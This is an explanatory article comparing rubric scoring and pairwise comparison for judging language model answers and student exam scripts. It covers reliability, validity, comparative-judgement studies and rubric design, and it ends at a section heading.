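# Judging language model answers by rubric or by pairwise comparison

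## Scoring an answer against a rubric, or choosing the better of two

Rubric scoring and pairwise comparison are the two main ways of judging open-ended text from a language model. A program can mark multiple-choice answers against a key, but many different texts could serve as a legal memo or a reply to a worried patient, so someone has to decide how good each one is. In rubric scoring, the judge marks each answer by itself against a written list of criteria with points or levels. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

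The judge may be a person or, increasingly, a large language model (LLM). An LLM judge receives instructions, a question and one or two answers, and returns a score or a choice. LLM judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental-hygiene chatbot, cites an early result that made them popular, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time.

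*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year. The answer must use bullet points, contain more than five words in capitals, and avoid the words "yes" and "no". One answer lists the facts plainly. Another gives the same facts in the same order, but opens by praising the user's "excellent observation" and calls the cold awe-inspiring. Both follow all three rules, so a judge using those rules as a rubric gives both full marks. A judge who sees the two side by side and must choose the better one can't use the rules to separate them, so if it picks one, it does so for some other reason, perhaps the flattery. The rubric doesn't check accuracy, because all three rules concern format, so an answer that put the Arctic on the equator could also earn full marks.

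Both methods are widely used. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and BigLaw Bench, a set of law-firm tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, score answers against rubrics. Visitors to Arena, the public site once called Chatbot Arena, vote between two answers. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, also uses pairwise comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain in *JudgmentBench* that benchmark builders rarely justify their choice of method.

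### Two distinctions, four combinations

Choosing between a rubric and pairwise comparison involves two decisions. One is whether the judge looks at a single answer (absolute scoring) or at two together (relative judgement). The other is whether to write down what counts as good. People usually apply rubrics to one answer at a time, and usually ask "which is better?" without further instruction, but the two decisions are independent. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three methods in current use: pairwise comparison, direct assessment (a number on a scale) and rubric-based evaluation (a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion).

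Direct assessment doesn't require written criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used as a baseline a judge model that rates each answer on a short numbered scale without a rubric. A judge can also use written criteria to compare two answers. In one of the tests in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), the judge receives a checklist for each question and applies it to both answers before choosing one.

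| | Criteria stated | Criteria unstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** (one answer at a time) | A judge awards points for each criterion in a HealthBench rubric | A judge rates the answer on a numbered scale without a rubric, as in the baseline of *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* |
| **Relative** (two answers together) | A judge applies a question's checklist to both answers and picks one, as in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* | A visitor to Arena votes for whichever answer they prefer |

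Some prompts fall between the columns. A prompt that asks for "accuracy and clarity" states criteria, but in far less detail than a list of twenty written for one question.

Published results that look contradictory often compare different cells of the table. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge pairs of written feedback on student essays. When the model scored each piece against yes-or-no rubric items and the higher total won, it matched the experts' preference on 125 of 136 pairs (91.9%). When it chose directly, without the items, it matched their preference on 107 (78.7%). This seems to favor rubrics over pairwise comparison, but *CriterAlign* (2026), which tried to predict human preferences between pieces of code, seems to find the reverse. A criteria-based method reached 55.0% at best when the judge took each answer separately, and 61.8% when the judge applied criteria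 to both answers together.

These results are compatible. *Beyond Score Prediction* crosses the table diagonally, from unstated and relative to stated and absolute, so its 13-point gain could come from the written items, from the separate scoring, or from both. *CriterAlign* moves straight down the left-hand column. It keeps the criteria and changes only whether the judge sees one answer or two. Written criteria may help, and seeing both answers may help as well. (The tasks differ too, and essay feedback may simply suit a checklist better than code does.)

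Tripathi and colleagues also stay in the left-hand column, since both of their prompts for the format questions ask how well an answer follows the format rules. *JudgmentBench* moves diagonally, because its pairwise prompt for LLM judges asks which answer better satisfies the task and lists no criteria. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, describes a study of four US law-school exams that is unusual in changing one thing at a time. GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' at .66 to .80 without a rubric and at .78 to .93 with the professor's own rubric, which is a move along the top row. Comparing answers in pairs with the rubric in view brought no further improvement. This is some evidence, from only four exams, that a written standard matters more in exam marking than the choice between scoring and pairwise comparison.

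Rubric scores preserve more information than a pairwise preference. Subtracting one answer's score from another's gives a preference, but, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nobody can work back from a preference to the criteria each answer met. A preference derived from scores may still differ from the one the judge would have given on seeing both answers, and the *CriterAlign* figures suggest it often does.

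### Agreeing, and being right

Reliability is how consistent a result stays when the judge or the occasion changes. Validity is how well the result reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly reliable but has no validity, because it ignores the quality of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found a milder form of this problem in two of them, which almost always repeated their verdicts but clearly favoured one position in the prompt.

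Studies in this literature often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the judges or noise. An ICC of 1 means that all judges give each answer the same mark; near 0, the marks barely depend on which answer the judge was reading. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks reached an ICC of .58, so roughly two-fifths of the variation did not come from differences between the essays. The mean of all 17 reached .96. Averaging alone accounts for the increase, because if one grader has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* graders has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which for 17 graders at .58 gives .96. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes one judge or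 a panel.

Rank correlation measures only how similarly two judges order the answers. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the common versions. A judge who gives every answer three points too many can still score 1. Nagl notes that this error is harmless for a ranking but decisive for a pass mark. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses a form of ICC that measures absolute agreement, so the error would lower it.

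Rank correlation can also make individual judges look more reliable than they are when researchers pool many judges first. Suppose each judge picks the better of two answers only 60 times in 100. A majority vote of 100 such judges, if they are independent, picks the better answer about 97 times in 100, so the pooled ranking is excellent even though any single verdict is little better than a coin flip.

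Neither statistic, computed between judges, says anything about validity. Take three answers and two judges who both mistake length for quality:

| Answer | Mark it deserves | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium length, partly correct | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long and mostly wrong | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The two judges agree almost perfectly, with an ICC of .98 and a rank correlation of 1, but both rank the answers in exactly the reverse of the order they deserve (each judge's rank correlation with the deserved marks is −1). With a third judge who had the same habit, the panel would appear even more reliable.

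In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 reason about free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then had three law students and three LLM judges rate how thorough the reasoning was. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, the LLM judges reached 0.41 among themselves and the students 0.09. Yet each LLM judge's rank correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. This contrast somewhat overstates the problem, because the students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and it is hard for any judge's ratings to correlate strongly with marks that vary so little. Students and models also ranked the three prompting methods under test in the same order. Still, the models' agreement with each other can't be taken as a sign that they judged as the students did.

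Language models can agree on a wrong answer because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The correlation was stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A panel of three LLM judges therefore provides less evidence than three independent judges would.

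Clearer criteria do not necessarily bring judges closer to expert ratings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an editor model rewrite the rubric clauses over which five LLM judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed with each other more than they did after edits to arbitrary clauses, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change (a difference of −0.007 in Kendall's tau, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two of the three datasets, agreement between judges did not rise by the amount the researchers had set in advance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether verdicts change when they should. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes to a text scored only 0.319 for responding to changes in the quality they were supposed to assess, so their verdicts were stable partly because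 they were insensitive to changes of either kind.

### Three ways to test a judging method

A fair test of rubrics against pairwise comparison would need a record of how good each answer really is, made without using either method. For most open-ended work, no such record exists. Yang and colleagues point out that each method is itself a definition of quality. Rubric scores are correct by definition if quality means meeting the criteria that experts wrote down, and pairwise choices are correct by definition if it means what experienced readers prefer. Researchers have three ways around this problem, all of them imperfect.

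**Agreement between raters.** The simplest test is to compare how often judges agree under each method. Its main weakness, noted in the table above, is that judges can agree because of length or tone. The raw figures for the two methods also aren't comparable, since two judges who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs, while two who pick marks out of 100 at random will hardly ever match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so 85% agreement on evenly split two-way choices becomes 0.70. However, kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. The three law students in the study by Raina and colleagues agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of the legal argument was present, but their kappa (in a version for several raters)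 was 0.14, because the step was almost always there and chance alone would have produced most of that agreement.

When a program or a proof can verify answers to a question, researchers can pair a right answer with a wrong one and see whether the judge picks the right one. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 such pairs, the best judges tested by Norman and colleagues were right about 96% of the time and the weakest about 65%. This is the strongest of the three tests, but it covers only answers that can be verified, and people use rubrics and comparisons mostly for those that can't. Substitutes for verification can mislead badly. In the human-rights study, for instance, the court's actual decision was a poor check on judgements of legal reasoning. Ratings of thoroughness had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model predicted the outcome correctly, and a program that always answered "violation"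 would have been right in 77% of cases without any reasoning.

Some researchers deliberately produce answers at known quality levels and test which method recovers the order. Tripathi and colleagues produced answers that break one, two or all three of the format rules. Yang and colleagues prompted a model for "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" legal work. Producing answers this way can change something else along with quality. In *JudgmentBench*, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so always choosing the longer answer would have recovered the order almost perfectly. Answers produced this way also tend to be good or bad in every respect, whereas real ones are often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow.

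The labels can be wrong, too. For the Arctic question, Tripathi and colleagues print a more confident version of the plain answer and present it as following the instructions equally well. But the question forbids the word "no", and this version uses it twice. A judge would be right to mark this version down, although the study's design treats the two answers as equal.

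## What exam boards found about marking and comparing in pairs

Examiners ranked candidates long before they gave them marks. Historians usually trace numerical marking to Cambridge in 1792. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, links the change to the growing number of candidates during the industrial revolution.

The argument for going back to comparison began with the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one. He also worked out how to turn many comparisons into positions on a scale. In the late 1990s Alastair Pollitt, then a research director at Cambridge Assessment, began to explore using the idea in exams. A marker who judges a script (a student's written answer) against a grade description is really comparing it with other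 scripts they remember, and different markers remember different ones. When a marker compares two scripts directly, Pollitt wrote in 2004, "the judge's standard cancels out". A lenient marker may find both scripts thorough and a strict marker may find neither thorough, but they can still agree on which is more thorough.

If a marker's impression of a script is its quality plus a fixed amount of leniency, the leniency cancels out when the marker compares two scripts, because it is the same in both impressions. But markers with different tastes may still choose different scripts, for example if one cares most about spelling and another about argument.

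### A real mark scheme

Exam boards in England mostly use analytic mark schemes, which are rubrics with a separate scale for each skill. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, print part of one for GCSE English Language, an exam that students usually take at 16. This part covers sentences, vocabulary, spelling and punctuation, and in shortened form it runs:

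| Level | Marks | Sentences and punctuation | Vocabulary and spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13–16 | Ambitious range of sentences that shapes meaning; punctuation used for effect | Precise and subtle words; very occasional slips in difficult spellings |
| 3 | 9–12 | Wide range, used deliberately; punctuation consistently accurate | Some ambitious words; occasional errors in difficult ones |
| 2 | 5–8 | Some range, mostly secure; occasional punctuation errors | Suitable words, some chosen for effect; occasional spelling errors |
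| 1 | 1–4 | Simple sentences with some attempt at complex ones; inconsistent punctuation | Straightforward words; simple ones mostly spelled correctly |

The marker decides which level the essay fits, then picks one of the four marks within it. A second, six-level scale covers content and organisation, and the two marks are added together. In the live exam, marking took an average of 8.9 minutes per essay.

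An essay with faultless punctuation and plain vocabulary belongs in level 3 by the third column and level 2 by the fourth, and the table doesn't specify how to balance the two. Holmes, Black and Morin mention this difficulty in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report for England's exams regulator, Ofqual. They add that marks can bunch just below a level boundary when many answers lack the one feature needed to cross it. The senior markers whom Walland and Benton consulted said that choosing the exact mark inside a level is also slow and hard.

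### How much disagreement a rubric removes

Without a rubric, markers can differ widely, as the 17 US law professors described earlier did. Nagl also describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. With that many markers, this gap exaggerates the typical disagreement. If the grades were roughly normally distributed, two markers picked at random would differ by about two points, which is still a lot for a student near a grade boundary. The disagreement shows that a reference answer alone doesn't settle how much each part of an answer is worth.

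Jonsson and Svingby concluded in a 2007 review that rubrics make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic, specific to the task, and accompanied by example answers or training for the markers. Nagl agrees, and adds that the German markers who use a binding sheet of points differ less from one another than those who don't. But markers with a shared rubric still vary in severity and interpret the same criterion differently. In one study of law marking, markers who shared criteria but had no moderation (meetings or checks to align them) did not mark consistently.

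Ofqual's figures from a national exam give an idea of how much trained examiners still disagree when they use a detailed mark scheme. Six to eight examiners marked the same answers to history questions that asked students to analyse sources. The average rank correlation between two examiners was only .52 to .54, while on most other questions in the same papers it was higher, up to .75. Holmes and colleagues used these source questions in their experiment because they were worth the most marks of the questions that every candidate had answered in each paper.

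### Ofqual's experiment with history answers

The experiment used 60 answers to each of three questions from the AS exam, which students usually take at 17. The marks came from the exercise just described. Between 12 and 15 examiners per question then judged the same answers in two other ways. In *anchored rank ordering*, each examiner ranked all 60 answers, using six or seven "anchor" answers that the principal examiner had chosen to represent different levels of quality. In pairwise comparison, each examiner saw 60 pairs on a screen and chose the better answer from each, and a Bradley–Terry model combined all the examiners' choices into one ranking.

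For both of these methods, examiners used a "construct map" instead of the mark scheme. The map was a diagram of the qualities that make a good historical answer, and they had studied it during a day of training. All three methods therefore had stated criteria, though the map was much looser than the scheme. The looser criteria did not visibly reduce agreement with the principal examiner: examiners' individual rankings had an average correlation of .59 with the principal examiner's, compared with .57 for their marks, a difference well within chance. The pooled rankings from the three methods were also much alike, with average correlations of .85 to .90.

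*Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* lists studies by other researchers in which pairwise comparisons of student writing correlated with rubric marks at between .51 and above .90. A correlation near the low end doesn't necessarily mean that the methods reward different things, since two examiners using the same mark scheme often agree no better.

Holmes and colleagues compared the rankings' accuracy by checking how well each predicted the students' marks on the other paper of the same history qualification. Averaged over the three questions, the correlations were .56 to .58 for all three methods. This test is useful because it doesn't treat any of the methods as the standard, but it is imprecise because the other paper tests partly different knowledge and its marks also contain errors.

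Pairwise comparison seems far ahead of marking only on reliability, and there the figures compare a whole panel with one examiner. Rankings pooled from a panel's comparisons had a reliability of .87 or .88, while one examiner's marks had a reliability of .52 to .54. By the averaging formula given earlier, the mean mark of seven examiners who correlate at .53 would have a reliability of .89, about the same as the panel rankings.

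### Whether comparing helps, or having many judges

Pairwise comparison may do well in exams simply because many people judge each script. Benton and Gallacher tested this explanation in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, using 150 GCSE English essays. 17 markers had each marked the essays in full, and 16 other examiners had compared them in random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons.

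Benton and Gallacher then used the marks to build an imitation of the comparison study. If the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, for example, they looked up the marks the first marker had given those two essays and counted the one with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They did the same for every pair, matching each judge to a different marker, and ran the results through the same statistical model. The imitation had as many judgements per essay as the real study, from as many people, but none of those people had compared essays. If seeing two essays together improves judgement, the real study should predict students' other English results better than the imitation does.

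| How the essays were scored | Minutes of examiner time per essay | Correlation with marks for English coursework | Correlation with English Literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | .48 | .54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's average and spread | 7 | .51 | .58 |
| Mean of two marks | 14 | .56 | .62 |
| Real pairwise comparisons | 23.5 | .57 | .61 |
| Imitation comparisons, built from marks | 94 | .56 | .65 |
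| Mean of 17 marks | 119 | .66 | .74 |

The imitation comparisons did about as well as the real ones. Much of the advantage that comparison had over a single mark came from having more judges. A simple correction for harsh or generous markers, which any exam board could apply to ordinary marks, recovered almost half of that advantage.

This is strong evidence against Thurstone's idea as an explanation for the success of comparison in exams, at least for this kind of essay. Each comparison may be no more accurate than one imitated from marks, but comparing is about four times as fast. The imitation needed 94 minutes of marking per essay and the real comparisons 23.5, because examiners spent about 3.5 minutes on a pair and an estimated 7 on marking one essay. The marking time is rough, since it comes from a questionnaire that asked examiners how long they took to mark two questions. The judges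 had also all marked this exam before, and may have had its mark scheme in mind while they compared.

The same essays can be used to test the claim that pairwise choices reward length. Very short essays scored badly under both methods, and very long ones did no better than those of average length. The relation between length and score was much the same whether examiners marked or compared, so expert judges showed no extra preference for length when comparing school essays. Surface features can still affect both methods. Nagl cites research in which law grades rose with length, neat handwriting and legal jargon. In a study where judges thought aloud while comparing, most of their remarks concerned relevant qualities, but handwriting and missing answers also influenced some decisions.

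### Time, and a simpler mark scheme

Marking and pairwise comparison both improve as more people judge each script, so a fair test must give them the same examiner time. Benton and Gallacher found that pairwise comparison took about as long as marking every essay three times but predicted other results only as well as marking it twice. Holmes and colleagues found results more favourable to comparison. On one of their history questions, about four comparisons per answer (10.5 minutes) predicted results on the other paper as well as one marker did. Five comparisons (12.5 minutes) did as well as two markers, whom they expected to need up to 30 minutes.

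That estimate is fragile. Holmes and colleagues didn't measure marking time, but assumed it was close to the roughly 15 minutes per answer that examiners reported for rank ordering. They also say that the statistical model was close to failing with only four or five comparisons per answer, so an exam board would have to collect more comparisons as a precaution.

Walland and Benton had better measurements. They recruited 15 experienced GCSE English markers and recorded the time each task took. For ordinary marking they used the marks and times from the live 2019 exam. Each of the three alternatives had its own set of 150 essays, so that nobody would speed up by rereading familiar work:

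- pairwise comparison, with up to about 19 comparisons per essay;
- rank ordering in packs of ten, with each essay in up to seven or eight packs;
- "levels-only" marking, in which the marker picks a level on each of the two scales but no exact mark within it, and up to five markers do this for each essay.

The measure of accuracy was again prediction, this time of the student's mark on a very similar essay in another paper.

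| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | .61–.73 (from earlier studies) | .60–.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | .63 | .62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | .84 | .71 |
| Rank ordering | 3 packs | 153 | .80 | .58 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 packs | 381 | .92 | .64 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | .38 | .61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | .75 | .71 |
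| Pairwise comparison | about 19 | 568 | .87 | .74 |

Three markers can each choose a level in roughly the time one marker needs with the full scheme, and the result predicts significantly better. Pairwise comparison also predicts significantly better, but takes about twice as long. With about 19 comparisons per essay, it has the best prediction in the table but takes nearly four times as long as ordinary marking.

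I would not read much into the ranking of the three alternatives by prediction, because the differences between them were not statistically significant. 

The rank-ordering essays were harder to predict even from their original marks, which probably put rank ordering at a disadvantage. The figures in the reliability column are only roughly comparable, because Walland and Benton calculated them differently for different methods.

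The levels-only row with a single marker may be the most useful for anyone writing a rubric. One marker choosing only levels predicted the other essay at .62. The full scheme reached .63 on the same essays but took almost three times as long, so choosing an exact mark within a level seems to have added almost nothing. Some of the time saved may be due to the setting, because the markers in the experiment were under less pressure than those in a live exam. The levels-only markers also kept the written description of every level, so the result supports using a simpler rubric but not going without one.

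### How many comparisons a script needs

Reliability in comparison studies usually means *scale separation reliability*. The model gives each script a score and a margin of error. Reliability is then (*V* − *E*) / *V*, where *V* is the variance of the scores and *E* is the average squared error. It approaches 1 when the scores are widely spread and the errors are small.

In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and .90 takes 26 to 37. The trials above fit these figures well. Walland and Benton reached .75 with 10 comparisons per essay, and Holmes and colleagues reached .87 or .88 with 23 to 27.

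Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the original data from 101 sets of comparisons, about a quarter of them from outside education. They recommend ten comparisons per script, calculated by dividing the total number of comparisons by the number of scripts. Each comparison involves two scripts, so a script appears in 20 comparisons on average, double the ten at the bottom of Verhavert and colleagues' range. For 100 essays, that means 1,000 comparisons, which would take about 61 hours at the speed of Walland and Benton's markers. Marking the essays once with the full scheme would take 15 hours.

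They also recommend aiming for a reliability of at least .8, although researchers have usually accepted .7. A more direct check is to split the judges at random into two groups, produce a ranking from each, and correlate the two sets of scores. Across the 101 datasets, 95% had a scale separation reliability above .7, but only 67% had a correlation above .7 between the two groups. Part of the gap arises because each group provides only half the data. When Kinnear and colleagues allowed for that, the correlation was above .7 in 32 of the 35 cases with a reliability above .8.

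These numbers are averages, and individual studies can fall well short of them. The number of comparisons per script explained only 28% of the variation in reliability between studies. In three of the datasets, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, and reliability stayed below .8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that this is because people like different foods, a disagreement that extra comparisons can't remove.

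### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Comparing a very good script with a very bad one is mostly wasted effort, because the result is predictable. Pollitt therefore proposed *adaptive* comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to pair scripts of similar quality. Kimbell and colleagues at Goldsmiths, University of London, built the first working system and tried it on 357 design and technology portfolios. The first four rounds paired portfolios with the same number of wins, and later rounds used estimated scores. The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of all possible pairs, and Pollitt calculated a reliability of .95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of .97 for 564 geography essays.

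Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment suspected that the pairing itself was producing these figures. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations that gave reliabilities above .8 even with random data, which contained no differences in quality to detect.

A tournament decided by coin tosses shows how this can happen. After four Swiss rounds, about one script in 16 has won every time by luck. From the second round on, it has faced only other winners, so its wins count as wins over strong opponents and the model gives it a very high score. Unlucky scripts get very low scores in the same way. This spreads out the scores, which increases *V* in the formula and therefore the reliability. With random pairs, a lucky script faces average opponents, so its wins raise its score less.

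Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, used real English essays to confirm the problem. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of .97. When judges compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, which leaves no room for selective pairing, reliability was .82. A separate study with random pairs gave only .70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. Kinnear and colleagues later found the same pattern across studies, with adaptive sessions averaging .92 and non-adaptive ones with a similar number of comparisons averaging .85.

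The company that ran the Goldsmiths software found that two panels' rankings of the same International Baccalaureate essays correlated at only .64, even though each panel had a reported reliability of about .95. But two studies of mathematics with the same software found correlations of .86 and .87 between panels, close to the reported reliability of about .9.

According to Kimbell, the developers accepted the criticism and changed the algorithm. The original version paired scripts so close in quality that the better one should win about two times in three. The new version pairs scripts that are further apart, so the better one should win at least four times in five. At the narrowest gap they recommend, the developers advise against trusting the reliability figure before the fifteenth round. Bramley told Kimbell that these changes were sensible, but questioned whether adaptive pairing was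 worth the trouble when random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more work. Kimbell replies that pairing can be more or less adaptive, and that a moderate amount of adaptivity still saves effort.

In simulations, the revised method passes .9 after 20 rounds, whereas Verhavert and colleagues found that 26 to 37 comparisons per script were necessary in practice. It is less clear whether the revised method would need fewer comparisons with real judges. In Benton and Gallacher's data, the older adaptive method used slightly more comparisons per essay than random pairing (14.4 against 13.4) and predicted students' other English results slightly less well.

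## Writing a rubric for an open-ended question

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is a good model for a rubric. Each of its rubrics is a list of criteria, which are statements about an answer worth between −10 and +10 points, and the judge decides whether each one is true. In total, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation (Zheng, Li et al., 2026, *ClinConsensus*). *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) uses HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, and quotes two of them. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in the paper's sample describe content to avoid.

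The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive points available:

score = points of criteria met / total positive points

"Meeting" a negative criterion therefore means making the mistake it describes. Take an invented question from a parent whose young child has a fever overnight:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
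|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | +5 | met | met |
| Says to keep offering fluids | +3 | met | met |
| Explains how to take the child's temperature | +2 | not met | met |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | **8/10** | **6/10** |

The short answer wins, but only because of choices that someone made while writing the rubric.

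### What the question tests

The rubric's writer first has to decide what a good answer should demonstrate. The fever rubric gives half its points to warning signs, so it mainly tests whether the model recognises an emergency. For law exams, Nagl recommends giving credit for arguments rather than bare conclusions. Otherwise, a student who guesses the right result would score better than one who argues well for a different result that a court could also accept.

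Sometimes the question needs revising. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The fever question has this fault because it doesn't give the child's age. The writer could add the age, or add a criterion that rewards asking for it. Adding the age is probably safer, since physicians disagreed most often (30% of cases) in conversations that test whether a model asks for missing information.

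Better questions won't remove most of the disagreement, however. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the wording of the criteria explained even less. Careless wording could still do harm, because HealthBench's physicians had already agreed on these 34 criteria.

The next decision is whether to write criteria for this question alone or to reuse general ones such as accuracy and clarity. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) gave LLM judges pairs of HealthBench answers, one written by a physician and one deliberately bad, and had them score each answer separately. The judges used no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or the criteria specific to that question. They identified the physician's answer most accurately with the question-specific criteria. With the coarser criteria, they often marked both answers as meeting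 every criterion, which produced ties.

The test favours specific criteria, though, because the researchers produced the bad answers by telling a model to follow rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions. Such answers are likely to miss the specific criteria while still looking clear and complete.

Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in their own benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Eleven models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the medical content of the case. An answer with little medical substance can therefore score respectably on a rubric with many general criteria.

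General criteria can work if something else supplies the detail. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law cases on which Nagl also worked, pairs ten general criteria with a sample solution for each case. Nagl reports that the benchmark's LLM judge correlated at .76 with the average score of three human graders. In another study, open models that graded German criminal-law cases with neither a rubric nor a sample solution had correlations near zero.

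### A sample solution or a marking scheme

A reference answer helps most when the judge couldn't answer the question on its own. But, as the German mock exam showed, a reference answer doesn't specify how much each part is worth, while a marking scheme does.

In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade 87 student answers to two German law cases, 71 in criminal law and 16 in public law. Each model graded with minimal instructions, with a marking scheme, with a sample solution, and with both the scheme and the solution. The table gives agreement with the human grades for two of the models, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

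| Material given to the judge | GPT-5, criminal law | GPT-5, public law | GPT-5.1, criminal law | GPT-5.1, public law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | .31 | .58 | .18 | .60 |
| Sample solution | .39 | .79 | .15 | .47 |
| Marking scheme | .56 | .85 | .15 | .40 |
| Both | .60 | .91 | .09 | .36 |

GPT-5 gained more from the scheme than from the solution, and most from having both. Its agreement with the instructor in public law, .91, equals that of human assistants who used the scheme. GPT-5.1 got worse with every addition. The cause is hard to identify because all the fuller prompts also contained the instructor's grading instructions, which may have hurt its grading as much as the scheme or the solution did.

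Results for the other models mostly favor the scheme. In public law, 12 of the 27 reached an agreement of at least .5 with the instructor when given either the scheme or the solution alone, and ten of those did better with the scheme. The two exceptions were GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. Many of the remaining models agreed poorly with the instructor whichever they were given.

These figures are rough because there was only one case per subject and only 16 public-law scripts. The criminal-law scheme also had a weaker basis, because a legal expert wrote it from the instructor's notes after assistants had already graded the scripts using a sample solution. GPT-5 still matched the assistants' grades better with the scheme than with the solution. Al Zubaer and colleagues consider a scheme less work to write than a full solution, so it is the better choice if there is time for only one. A new judge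 model still needs testing on some graded answers, as the GPT-5.1 results show.

### Listing the criteria

A judge may not look for omissions unless the rubric has a criterion for them. Asgari, Ying and colleagues tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), using security reports on 12 imitation cloud-computing systems. They planted faults in each system, so they knew which reports were correct and which had missed or invented something. Without a checklist, three Claude models passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a planted fault.

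*PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, requires each criterion to be a complete sentence that the judge can understand by itself. "Mentions fluids" would fail this standard in the fever rubric, because an answer that told the parent to withhold fluids would also meet that criterion. Rubric writers also receive several AI-generated answers to each question, so they can try out the criteria before anyone uses them.

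The right number of criteria depends on the question. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that short lists missed essential content and long ones spread the marks over minor details. Most of their cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so they fixed the number at 30. When physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that these answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. A list this long describes an ideal answer that few busy doctors would write, so 34% doesn't mean what it would in a school exam. Zheng and colleagues therefore report a second score that gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least ten criteria.

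### Criteria written by experts and by models

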